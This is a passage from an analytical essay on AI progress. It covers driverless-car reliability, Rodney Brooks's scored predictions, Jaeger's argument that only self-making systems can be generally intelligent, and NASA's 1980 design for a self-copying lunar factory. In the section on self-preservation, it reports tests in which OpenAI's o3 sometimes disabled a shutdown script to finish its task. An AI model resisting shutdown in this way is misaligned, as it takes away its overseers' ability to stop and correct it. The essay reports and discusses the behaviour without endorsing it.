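At the second company, there are 10,000 kinds of failure, each occurring once every 100 million miles. To reach 99.99%, engineers have to fix 99% of these kinds. Even if they can fix each kind after seeing it once, the fleet must drive about 460 million miles (100 million × ln 100) to encounter that many, which would take 46 years. The two companies cannot be distinguished by their failure rate alone.

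A larger fleet shortens the wait. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would cover 460 million in about three and a half years. Better generalisation also shortens the wait, because if a car that has learned to go round a fallen ladder can also cope with a fallen tree, engineers have far fewer kinds of situation to deal with. Companies can also practise in simulation, but only on situations that someone has thought of or found a way to generate.

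Real engineers also can't count on fixing a problem at the first attempt. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after incidents that included cars driving into construction zones. It made changes and began gradually restoring the rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and in another incident a car tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company paused freeway rides everywhere. Waymo told Sataua that there were no injuries or collisions. Construction zones aren't very rare, but their layouts vary a great deal.

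The formula also assumes that unusual situations arise one at a time. A company with only enough staff for an average day would be overwhelmed if many cars needed help at once, as happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked the streets.

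How reliable a machine has to be depends on the consequences of its failures. A taxi that recognises it is stuck can stop and ask for help, which is partly how Waymo could open before its cars could handle everything. A coding agent can fail a test, try again and deliver only the version that passes. The long wait for driverless cars is therefore a better guide to how soon robots will work close to people than to how soon software will do desk jobs.

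### Brooks's predictions of January 2018

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), a list of predictions with dates for cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He had noticed that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He promised to review the list every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday, so that readers could hold him accountable.

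He labelled his predictions "by" a given year, "no earlier than" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. The table gives some of the main predictions on cars, robots and AI.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | No earlier than 2021 | Correct, unless Waymo's 2020 service near Phoenix counts |
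| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks has declared it correct early |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within an area of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this, but Brooks does not count it |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Correct: the share was below 8.5% in 2025 |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Brooks counts LLMs, in 2023 |
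| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repetition | In use by 2025 | Too optimistic, according to Brooks |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks has declared it correct early |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Brooks had seen no plausible demonstration by July |
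| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. In late July he judged seven more before their dates arrived, which left 19 open. Five of the seven were "no earlier than" predictions about cars and robots, and he judged all five correct. He now thinks one of his "by" predictions, that some city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, is "in grave danger".

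Brooks will almost certainly be right about the 50 cities. In July he expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and did not expect it to reach 50 in 2027. Waymo has already passed ten, but it would have to more than triple its total in 2027 to reach 50.

Brooks's weakest verdict on his own predictions concerns taxis that stop anywhere. He wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", though it had arrived eight years earlier than he predicted. He did not mark himself wrong, because people had expected cars that needed no human help, and instead put the prediction in a category he calls "hemming and hawing". In July, he relaxed his test for the 50-city prediction to allow remote helpers. By that test, his 2032 prediction for the taxis has failed.

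Brooks also argues in his defence that Waymo chooses where to stop. On a ride this summer it left him somewhere other than his house, even after he had spent 20 minutes on the line with customer support. In a discussion of the 2025 scorecard, the essayist gwern called such complaints "absurd to the point of dishonesty". That is too harsh, since a passenger who cannot walk far needs to get out at the right door. But a taxi that usually stops near the right place is still much closer to what Brooks described than he expected anyone to get before 2032.

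### What Brooks missed about language models

Brooks answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he saw LLMs coming. He had predicted that the next big thing would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published papers about it. The paper that introduced the transformer, which LLMs use, had appeared in June 2017. But he did not expect the next big thing to be LLMs. In January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

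He is also generous to himself in counting LLMs as something "beyond deep learning", because an LLM is a very large deep-learning network. Deep learning may simply have had much further to go than he thought. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", as the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported. That was too gloomy, since AI was proving famous conjectures less than three years later.

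Brooks was too optimistic about the conversational agent. He finds that LLMs speak better than he expected but fall short because they lack lasting memory of past events, a criticism similar to Dwarkesh Patel's complaint about continual learning. He thinks they will need a record of past episodes and probably continuous updating of the network.

Brooks also says he did not foresee how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would increase. SpaceX had launched it 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, so the running total grew by about 38% a year. Brooks calls this a very high rate for any complex technology, and it is an exception to his rule that hardware spreads slowly.

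### Five predictions for 2036

In spring 2025 Brooks added five predictions about the period up to 1 January 2036. Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, expects the following:

1. The successful quantum computers will imitate particular physical systems directly, and will matter mostly for materials and physics.
2. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether driverless cars succeed in the US. The key figure will be how often people have to intervene, because that determines profit.
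3. Robots' dexterity in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems.
4. Researchers will try artificial neurons much more complex than today's, which follow a design from 1960, but no clear winner will emerge by 2036.
5. LLMs will need to explain which data led to their answers, and companies will compete over mechanisms that keep the models under control.

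Several of these predictions will be hard to score. Brooks says that dexterity may "improve markedly" and still be pathetic, but he doesn't say how good it would have to be to no longer count as pathetic. The prediction about Waymo and Zoox is clearer, since it would fail if Tesla came to dominate the American market.

### How much such a record can show

A "no earlier than" prediction is easy to satisfy, because it comes true if the event happens in the stated year, any time after it, or never. Someone who knew nothing about cars or robots could have written "no earlier than 2050" beside every item in 2018 and been right about most of them so far. Such predictions are informative only when other people expect the event sooner. Many did in 2018, so Brooks deserves credit for disagreeing with an industry that turned out to be wrong. His predictions that also have a "by" date are better tests,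 because the event can happen too early or too late, but there are few of them.

Brooks also scores his own predictions. He has kept the original wording and readily admits when he was too optimistic, but he is slower to admit when he was too pessimistic, as his scoring of driverless taxis shows. The score would be more useful if an independent judge had applied rules fixed in 2018. Brooks gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether the predictions he was surest of came true more often than the others.

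Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made dated forecasts about driverless cars for about as long. In March 2019 the columnist Cringely (2019) predicted that they would not arrive that year, whatever Musk said. The next month Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the front of each car. That October, by Brooks's account, Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he spoke only of doubling a fleet of about 30. He also wanted to be in six more cities by the end of the year, but Tesla was operating in none of them.

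Brooks's date of 2032 for taxis that stop anywhere in a city was about eight years too late by the lenient test. Musk's million robotaxis are already six years overdue, and Waymo's whole fleet is less than half a percent of that number. Brooks has been the better guide to how fast companies deploy driverless cars, though anyone who took his 2032 date literally would not have expected San Francisco's service so soon.

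Someone who is good at forecasting deployment may not be good at forecasting what a laboratory can build. Brooks himself separates the two. In his essay on time scales, he says that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to mature but may then bring major improvements every six months. Software typically takes another 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and a technology needs over 50 years of wide use to reshape the world economy. When a reader asked whether AI might be shortening these periods, Brooks called that the "this time is different" mistake. His historical examples are a good reason to expect slow adoption, but none of those technologies could do research on its own successor.

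The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is about capability, so Brooks's success with his taxi predictions is only weak evidence against it. If a company built such a system next year, that alone would not make any of his five predictions for 2036 wrong.

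## The living cell: the argument that only self-making systems can be generally intelligent

Rodney Brooks expects robots to take longer than their makers promise. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues that programs like today's will almost certainly never be generally intelligent, because they don't make themselves, as even a bacterium does.

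### How a cell makes itself

A cell turns nutrients into its own parts. To make a protein, it joins small molecules called amino acids into a chain, in the order its DNA specifies. The chain is useless until it folds into a particular shape. Most chains fold on their own, but only if the temperature, the acidity, the salts and the other molecules around them are right. Boiling an egg pulls the proteins in the white out of shape and they tangle into a solid, although the order of their amino acids has not changed.

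The cell therefore has to keep its interior within narrow limits. It does this with a membrane, a thin film of fatty molecules containing proteins that let some substances in and pump others out. These pumps work only once they have folded, and their folding depends on the interior they help maintain. Jaeger follows the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr in describing three processes that rely on one another.

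| Process | What it supplies | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | Protein chains, membrane fats, the building blocks of DNA | Enzymes, which are folded proteins that speed up particular reactions |
| Folding and assembly | Working enzymes and pumps | Protein chains and a stable interior |
| Transport through the membrane | Nutrients and a stable interior | Membrane fats and working pumps |

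A cell needs food and energy from outside, but it makes all the machinery that processes them. A candle flame also keeps itself going by drawing in wax and air, but it does not make the wick.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. Briscoe and Dini (2010) quote their definition in *Towards Autopoietic Computing*. An autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products continually regenerate the network that made them. Those products also make the system a distinct thing in space, as a membrane does for a cell. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than factories and other people built its walls.

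### From self-making to intelligence

Reduced to its main steps, Jaeger's argument is as follows:

1. General intelligence includes setting goals of one's own.
2. Such goals come from the need to stay alive.
3. Only a system that makes itself has that need.
4. Programs do not make themselves.
5. Programs therefore cannot be generally intelligent.

The argument starts from a list of seven abilities that he takes from the psychologist Herbert Roitblat. He thinks programs can reason, solve problems and learn, at least in part, but cannot use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ambiguity or find new ways to represent what they know.

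Having a goal, in his sense, doesn't require thought or consciousness. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison, which helps it survive, and nobody gave it that task. A program always acts for whoever set its task, even if the task is as vague as continuing a piece of text. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* reaches a similar conclusion from biology, arguing that when a machine seems to have agency, the agency really belongs to its makers.

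### Whether software could build its own hardware

Jaeger compares cells with computers to support the claim that programs do not make themselves. Engineers keep software and hardware separate so that one machine can run any program. Running a program does not rebuild the chips. In a cell, DNA is a little like software and proteins are a little like hardware, but the two cannot be separated, because DNA specifies the proteins and proteins read and copy the DNA. The cell's interior, which no gene specifies, also helps determine how a protein folds.

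An obvious reply is that software could run a chip factory. In *The Cyborg Myth*, the text of a February 2026 talk, Jaeger answers that something has to make the factory's machines, something else has to make the machines that make those, and so on until people step in.

The same regress seems to apply to cells, since it takes enzymes to make enzymes. Cells avoid it because their processes make one another and because each cell inherits a working set from its parent. A group of factories could avoid it in the same way. People would have to build the first ones, but the factories could then make each other's machines, provided that together they could make every part. The regress therefore shows that self-making machines must collectively make one another, but it doesn't rule out building them. Jaeger also objects that today's metals and silicon compounds are probably too rigid for such an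 organisation. This is a problem of materials, which engineers may or may not overcome.

Other researchers are less sceptical about machines. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, thinks LLMs are close to autopoietic because they already write code and training data for new LLMs. This seems generous, as LLMs do not make the chips or electricity they run on. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which sets out a general theory of agency, allows that an LLM could become part of a larger physical organisation that rebuilds what it needs to keep running. The agent would then be the whole organisation, not the model. Step 4 is true of a model on its own, but a brain could not keep itself alive on its own either.

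### Engine blocks, coconuts and the large world

Jaeger also argues that organisms and programs face different kinds of problem. Programs work in what he calls a small world, where everything that could matter has already been specified, as it is by the rules of chess. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before trying to solve it. His point resembles Landgrebe and Smith's claim that programs can't cope with a changing, non-ergodic world, but he emphasises deciding what is relevant more than they do.

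That decision can lead to another regress. To narrow a search, one has to know which features of the situation matter, and finding that out requires another search. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger and his co-authors argue that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms avoid this regress. A bacterium avoids it because evolution has equipped it to detect sugar and poison, which both matter to its survival.

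Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, apply the idea to everyday objects. A person can use a screwdriver to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can become the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list all such uses in advance, and one use does not imply another, because a paperweight only has to be heavy while a coconut cracker needs a hard corner. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, argue more formally that set theory cannot describe these possibilities.

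According to Roli and colleagues, a program can only combine properties and rules that it already has. It could work out how to crack the coconut if it had the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that coconuts are breakable, and that hitting a breakable object against such a corner breaks it. A robot without this information might bump into the block by chance, but it could not determine that "hard and sharp" was a useful discovery and "moves to the left" was not.

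Roli and colleagues are probably right that nobody can write the list, but inventors do not use one. The description also fits older planning programs, whose designers entered each fact by hand, better than it fits LLMs. An LLM's training text covers hard corners, breaking things and coconuts, although nobody chose those facts for the task. Roli and colleagues reply that whatever a learning program finds was already implicit in its data and in the measure of success its designers chose. But a person who thinks of the trick also relies on knowing about corners and shells, so that background should not disqualify only the program's discovery.

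They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, comparing his work to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, and conclude that such an insight "is not algorithmic". But in 2026 programs proved the local smoothing conjecture and that VP differs from VNP. Either major discoveries in mathematics do not need that kind of insight, or programs can have it. The proofs are easier to reconcile with Jaeger's 2023 paper, which lists long mathematical proofs among the well-defined tasks where programs beat people.

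His claims about ambiguity have held up less well. He wrote that programs cannot deal with ambiguous problems because a purely formal system contains no double meanings. Yet today's LLMs explain puns and cope with sentences like Bar-Hillel's about the box in the pen. He could answer that the meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text and those who read the output. That may be right about meaning, but it does not support his claim about what programs can do. The freelance projects are better evidence for him, because the clients' descriptions left much open to interpretation and even the best agent usually failed.

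### Whether work requires goals of one's own

Most people work towards aims that somebody else chose. An accountant, for example, does not decide whether a client should pay tax. People do set smaller goals along the way, but so do AI agents. Claude decided what to stock in Anthropic's office shop, and GPT-6 Astra had to work out what counted as winning in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Neither model had to decide first that it wanted to run a shop or play a game.

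Some work, such as founding a charity or choosing a question to research for ten years, depends more on what a person cares about. Even here someone can supply the motive, for example by asking a model to find an important problem that it has a good chance of solving. Whether it chooses well then depends on its judgement. Toby Ord may be right that current systems are poor at asking powerful questions, but showing that this is because they are not alive would take a further argument.

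The agents' failures on freelance projects do not support step 1 either. The client supplied the goal in every project, so the agents' lack of their own goals cannot explain why they did badly.

Some people with brain damage lose much of their drive but little of their ability. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage deep in the brain who would do nothing for hours unless someone prompted them. When prompted, they could still carry out complicated tasks, and some scored normally on intelligence tests. This suggests that a person can use general intelligence while setting very few goals. It does not show that a mind could develop without any motives, because these patients had learned their skills while they still had ordinary ones.

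Some philosophers who doubt that LLMs are agents distinguish agency from ability. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe ChatGPT as a “library-that-talks”. They conclude that it has no purposes of its own but can carry out tasks that serve someone else's purposes.

van Lier (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, proposes a definition of agency that does not mention self-making. To count as an agent, a system's actions and goals must always depend on its history, its adaptable range of abilities and its surroundings. The LLMs of the time did not qualify, but van Lier thought a combination of existing designs might. One gave simulated characters a memory of their past, and the other planned and ran chemistry experiments.

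### Real and imitated self-preservation

Even if general intelligence requires goals of one's own, they may not have to come from the need to stay alive. People starve themselves in protest, die for their countries and give up having children to write. Jaeger acknowledges such exceptions, but explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to relatives or other members of the species, and says that suicide takes considerable effort against a strong instinct. This is a reasonable account of how animals came to have goals, but it does not rule out a system acquiring them in some other way.

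He also argues that nothing is at stake for a program, since people can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works. But clinics keep human embryos frozen for years, and some later grow into children, so a long pause does not rule out a life with goals. A more important difference is that a company can usually restore a model from a backup, while nobody can restore a dead person. A robot with a unique memory and no backup would be closer to the person's position, though it still would not be making itself.

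AI agents sometimes act as if they wanted to survive. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This may reflect a wish to live, but the model could also be imitating the many characters in its training text who resist death, or staying on so that it can finish its task.

In Sheffield's interview *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, Jaeger pointed out that a person has to describe the personality of an agent like OpenClaw in a "soul file" before it starts to act. He regards the lifelike behaviour that follows as designed by people. He may well be right that today's agents only imitate self-preservation, but an agent that only imitates it can still disable a shutdown script.

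The distinction matters for predicting or controlling agents only if it leads to different behaviour. An imitation might fail in a situation unlike anything in the training text, where a creature with a real need to survive would improvise. Researchers can test this claim about generalisation without deciding what is alive.

*Modelling the Threat from AI* describes the opposite case, agency without much intelligence. It notes that bacteria, slime moulds and insects were robust agents long before evolution produced cognition, and warns that digital systems might similarly acquire lifelike agency without being very intelligent. This shows that agency and intelligence need not develop together, though it does not prove that high intelligence can exist without agency.

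### Whether intelligence requires reproduction

A stronger version of the argument, that a machine has to reproduce before it can be intelligent, is plainly wrong as a claim about individuals. Sterile people are as intelligent as anyone else, and a bacterium can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions but cannot plan.

Hintze gives an artificial example of reproduction without intelligence. A program of 1,791 bytes trains a small neural network to recite the program's own text. When prompted with “Let there be life!”, the network writes that text, and a computer runs it to train the next network. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 copies were exact. The rest contained errors and could not reproduce.

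Hintze then added comments to the program, which are lines that the computer copies but never runs. One network miswrote the word "ever" in a comment as "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake. These networks therefore reproduce and pass on mutations, as organisms do, but they can do nothing else. A leading LLM can do far more, but Hintze finds that reproducing a large model by having it teach a new one what it has learned would be too expensive for now.

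A defender could still apply the argument to the species rather than the individual, because human intelligence exists only as a result of reproduction and natural selection over countless generations. Human brains did evolve this way, but it does not follow that every intelligent thing needs its own evolutionary history. LLMs also owe their existence to human evolution, since people built them and wrote most of what they learn from.

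The version of the argument that survives is about self-making rather than copying. A sterile person's body still builds and repairs itself, as does a bacterium that never divides. This version is also closer to the original theory, which, according to Briscoe and Dini, treats circular organisation rather than reproduction as the core of life. Self-making can be at most a necessary condition for general intelligence, because bacteria make themselves and are not generally intelligent.

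Every generally intelligent being so far has been alive, but that alone does not show that self-making is necessary for general intelligence. All of them have also had carbon-based bodies, and Jaeger himself allows that minds might exist in “utterly alien chemistries”. He needs the argument about goals to explain why self-making is essential and carbon is not, so the doubts about that argument affect this one too.

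Hintze objects that no organism is fully self-sufficient either. People need certain amino acids from their food, and a virus needs a host cell to copy it. The food example misses Jaeger's point, because people get materials from outside but make their own enzymes. The virus is a better example, since it also uses the host's machinery, but many biologists do not count viruses as alive.

A practical version of the argument is only that machines depend on people for parts and repairs. This limits how long AI could last without people, but not how well it can think while people maintain it.

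### A conclusion about life and a forecast about work

Jaeger has become more emphatic since 2023. In *The Cyborg Myth* he says it is "not an open empirical question" whether current computers can support selfhood or sentience, because their design rules it out. He dismisses talk of AGI as moot. In Sheffield's interview he says that an LLM will never be able to think, however much data its developers add. He does not rule out artificial agents in principle, but expects a real one to come from a biology laboratory.

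Whether AGI requires a self depends on what "generally intelligent" means. If it means having the concerns of a living being, the argument is at least coherent, and no test score could refute it. If it means being able to do all human work, Jaeger has to show that some of that work requires those concerns. We can test whether a program can run a hospital ward or edit a podcast, even if we can't test whether it has a self.

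Other theorists dispute the sharp line between organisms and machines. In *Evolution as Cosmic Cognition* (Segall, 2024), the philosopher Matt Segall and the evolutionary theorist Richard Watson discuss whether living organisation is a matter of degree. Segall thinks it is, while Jaeger and his co-authors, whose paper on relevance he had just reviewed, insist on a difference in kind. In Antikythera's *Survival*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further and argues that life is computational, because anything that builds itself and evolves without limit must contain a general-purpose computer. The biologist Michael Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, thinks that formal models leave out part of what both organisms and machines can do. If he is right, an actual computer may not have the same limits as a mathematical model of computing.

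The most technical support for a sharp line comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no simulation can capture everything an organism might do. Jaeger explains this by a circle in the cell, where protein folding and the cell's interior each define the other. He thinks this circle keeps producing new possibilities, so nobody can list all the cell's possible states in advance. Other circular definitions can be harmless. His example is “the biggest fish in the pond”, which defines a fish by reference to a group that includes it. A computer with a list of weights could find that fish at once.

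Briscoe and Dini report a stronger claim, that autopoietic systems are not computable at all because they create an unpredictable number of new states. That reason is not sufficient, because a program can also keep creating new states, and no general method can predict how many it will need. Jaeger accepts that programs can partly reproduce self-making dynamics, and denies only that they can do so completely.

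The missing part may matter little for work. Roli and colleagues compare Rosen's result with Gödel's proof that formal systems of arithmetic leave some true statements about numbers unprovable. They say that relevant statements of this kind are “exceedingly rare in practice”, and mathematicians still use number theory. They also accept that “powerful AI systems” with impressive general abilities may be possible. If the gaps in what programs can do are equally rare, a program could do almost any job without being alive.

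## NASA's design for a factory that copies itself, and machines built since

No machine has yet copied itself from raw materials, as a bacterium does, though it is logically possible. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build its own duplicate if it had a supply of parts. Supplying the parts is the harder problem, and a 1980 NASA study sketched a factory that would make them from the soil of the Moon. Nobody has built it, but the study's questions are still a good way to judge the self-copying machines that people have built.

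### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of the study, lists some old arguments that machines cannot reproduce. One is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. Another is that a machine would need a full description of itself to copy itself. Since the description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

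Von Neumann's machine avoids both problems. It has four components:

- a constructor, which builds whatever a set of instructions describes
- a copier, which duplicates instructions without acting on them
- a controller, which tells the other two when to work
- a set of instructions, which describes the constructor, copier and controller but not itself

He imagined the machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the instructions call for, and throws it back if not. It reproduces in three steps:

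1. The constructor reads the instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier duplicates the instructions.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, writes this in symbols. Let A be the constructor, B the copier, and d(X) the instructions for a machine X. Then

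A with d(X) produces X

B with d(X) produces d(X)

If D is a machine that combines A and B, then

D with d(X) produces X with d(X)

This holds for any machine X, including D itself, so D with its own instructions produces another D with its own instructions, which can do the same. This requires both a constructor and a copier. A constructor alone, given instructions for a constructor, builds another one, but the new one has no instructions and so can't build a third. A copier alone can copy instructions but can't build machines.

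The machine avoids an endless description by using one set of instructions in two ways. *Dalek* (2026), a design for software agents based on von Neumann's machine, explains that the constructor interprets the instructions and the copier copies them. Living cells use their DNA in the same two ways. Von Neumann presented his scheme in 1948, five years before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

Doubrovinski uses this double role to distinguish things that reproduce from things that their surroundings copy, such as a page in a photocopier. If someone bends the machine's arm, its offspring will still have straight arms, because the machine builds them from the instructions. Changing the instructions to specify a longer arm would give every descendant a longer arm.

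### What the proof assumes

Von Neumann described the machine in its sea of parts only informally. His proof is about a more abstract version on an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann designed a pattern of squares that extends an arm into a blank area, turns the squares there into a copy of itself, gives the copy its instructions and starts it.

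The proof shows that self-copying involves no contradiction and that a machine can make another as complex as itself. But the pattern in the proof copies itself onto blank squares, which never run out and take no energy to change. It also depends on every signal arriving correctly, and NASA notes that it has very little ability to inspect or repair anything. A real machine has to find materials and power, and its parts wear out.

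Von Neumann also saw that self-reproduction becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. NASA's example is a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. So when someone announces a self-copying machine, it helps to ask how much of the work was already done in making the parts.

### A 100-ton seed for the Moon

NASA became interested in self-copying factories because of the cost of launching equipment. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 1979 workshop that considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. An ordinary factory of that size would take 6,000 years, but one that first made more factories would take less than 20. That September, NASA's head, Robert Frosch, said in a speech that the technology already existed and that engineers could develop such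 a machine in "a decade or so".

The following summer, 65 scientists, engineers and NASA staff met in California for ten weeks to study automation in space. According to Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the leaders had quietly decided to avoid the controversial subject of self-copying machines, but Frosch insisted that the study include it. Freitas and three others then formed a separate team.

One of the team's designs starts with a 100-ton "seed", which was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots unpack it over a year into a round factory 120 metres across. It then works as follows:

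1. Mining robots scrape up soil around the factory and haul it in.
2. A chemical plant separates the minerals and uses acid to extract the elements.
3. A fabrication plant casts parts from aluminium, magnesium, iron and melted rock, finishes them with lasers, and makes electronics.
4. Assembly robots fit the parts together, and mobile robots install the new machines at the factory's edge.

Other robots melt soil into slabs with focused sunlight to extend the floor. A roof of solar cells supplies the power, a central computer runs the factory, and radio beacons guide the mobile robots. The factory was supposed to make 100 tons of its own components each working year, enough for a second seed.

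The team called its figures crude, and its mass estimate for most of the fabrication plant ranged from 137 kilograms to 20 tons. It put the whole seed at 63 to 146 tons, excluding about 3 tons for making electronics. The factory would need about 1.7 megawatts of power, but the team thought its other design, a larger factory that builds complete copies of itself, might need tens of gigawatts.

The team estimated that the seed's computers would have to store about 270 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a phone. But nobody has written the software to run such a factory.

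The team also proposed working up to a self-copying factory in four phases. In Phase A, a robot builds a duplicate from ready-made parts and copies its program into it. The duplicate must then build another, which the team called the fertility test. In Phase B, the robot gets additional parts so it can also make useful products. In Phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and other stock, so it must make its own parts and the machines that make them. In Phase D, it receives only soil and ore.

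### Three kinds of closure

Closure is the share of its own needs that a self-copying system can meet. NASA distinguishes three kinds:

- Matter: can the system obtain and shape all the materials it consists of?
- Energy: can it generate enough power, in the right form?
- Information: can it control every step of the work?

A system with full closure still takes in soil and sunlight, as a plant does, but it does so without help.

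For each kind, the designers have to ask whether the system can make everything it needs, in sufficient number, and fast enough. Suppose a copy of a factory needs 10,000 ball bearings within a year. A factory that cannot make bearings fails the first test. One with only enough steel for 6,000 fails the second. One that makes 1,000 a year fails the third, because it would take ten years to make all 10,000.

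### Whether the list of parts ever ends

Long before Jaeger objected that a factory's machines need other machines to make them, NASA's team had put the problem into numbers.

The designers begin with a list of parts. To make those parts, they have to add machines, which contain new parts of their own. If each part on the list requires r new parts on average, the total is

original parts × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = original parts ÷ (1 − r)

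The sum has a limit only if r is below 1. For a factory that starts with 10,000 parts, the totals are as follows.

| New parts needed per part (r) | Total parts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Small differences in r matter a lot when r is close to 1, and nobody has measured r for a real factory. r would also change as the list of machines grows. A lathe can make parts for many machines, including other lathes, so a factory with a longer list is more likely to already have the machine it needs.

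In a paper on the same design, Freitas and Zachary (1981) point out that industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, so some finite set is enough. But that set is enormous and includes human workers. They add that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

### How much soil the last few per cent takes

Matter closure also depends on what the ground contains. The soil needed for each kilogram of factory is

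soil needed = share of the element in the factory ÷ (share in the soil × share recovered)

Suppose a factory is 30% iron by weight. The soil of the Moon's dark plains is 13.2% iron, and NASA's team assumed that the chemical plant would recover 93% of each element. Each kilogram of factory would then need 0.30 ÷ (0.132 × 0.93), or about 2.4 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of that soil, so if the factory is just 0.1% copper, each kilogram of factory needs about 75 kilograms of soil. The same soil also supplies the iron, so the robots must dig about 75 kilograms in total, the amount needed for the scarcest element.

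The team limited its design to 18 elements, for example by using aluminium wires insulated with spun rock. Full closure, with every material extracted from local soil, required 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, or 4,500 tons a year. A factory using American industry's mix of 84 elements would have needed 2,984 kilograms per kilogram, or nearly 300,000 tons a year. Either factory could reach 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms per kilogram. Most of the soil was needed for the last tenth of the materials, so the team thought it might be cheaper to import them.

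### Five hundred factories or twelve thousand

Suppose that the seed spends its first year unpacking and that every factory then builds one copy of itself a year. The number of factories after T working years is

N = 2^(T − 1)

After ten years there are 2⁹, or 512. Each makes 100 tons a year, so together they make 51,200 tons. (Both the NASA report and Freitas and Zachary's paper print the output as 100 × log₂ N, but their totals follow 100 × N.)

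Growth is faster if all the factories work together on each new one. The first takes a year to build its successor, two take half a year to build the third, and N factories take 1/N of a year to build the next. Not counting the setup year, the time to reach N factories is about

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

NASA's figures for cooperating factories follow this formula, so they leave out the setup year that the figures for separate factories include. With that year included, ten years of cooperation would give about 4,550 factories and 455,000 tons a year.

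| Working years | Factories, each building its own copy | Output, tons a year | Factories, all cooperating | Output, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 200 | 4 | 400 |
| 5 | 16 | 1,600 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1,236,700 |

When factories cooperate, new machinery starts contributing immediately instead of at the end of the year, so the total grows about 2.7-fold each year rather than doubling, as with continuously compounded interest. By the tenth year, though, 12,367 factories would together have to finish a new one every 43 minutes, with no time lost to transport or queues. The million tons is therefore an upper limit rather than a forecast.

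NASA's table also counts 10 working years as 20 calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night. Lack of space might slow growth too, because a factory surrounded by others can't build next to itself and has to get soil from further and further away.

### Vitamin parts

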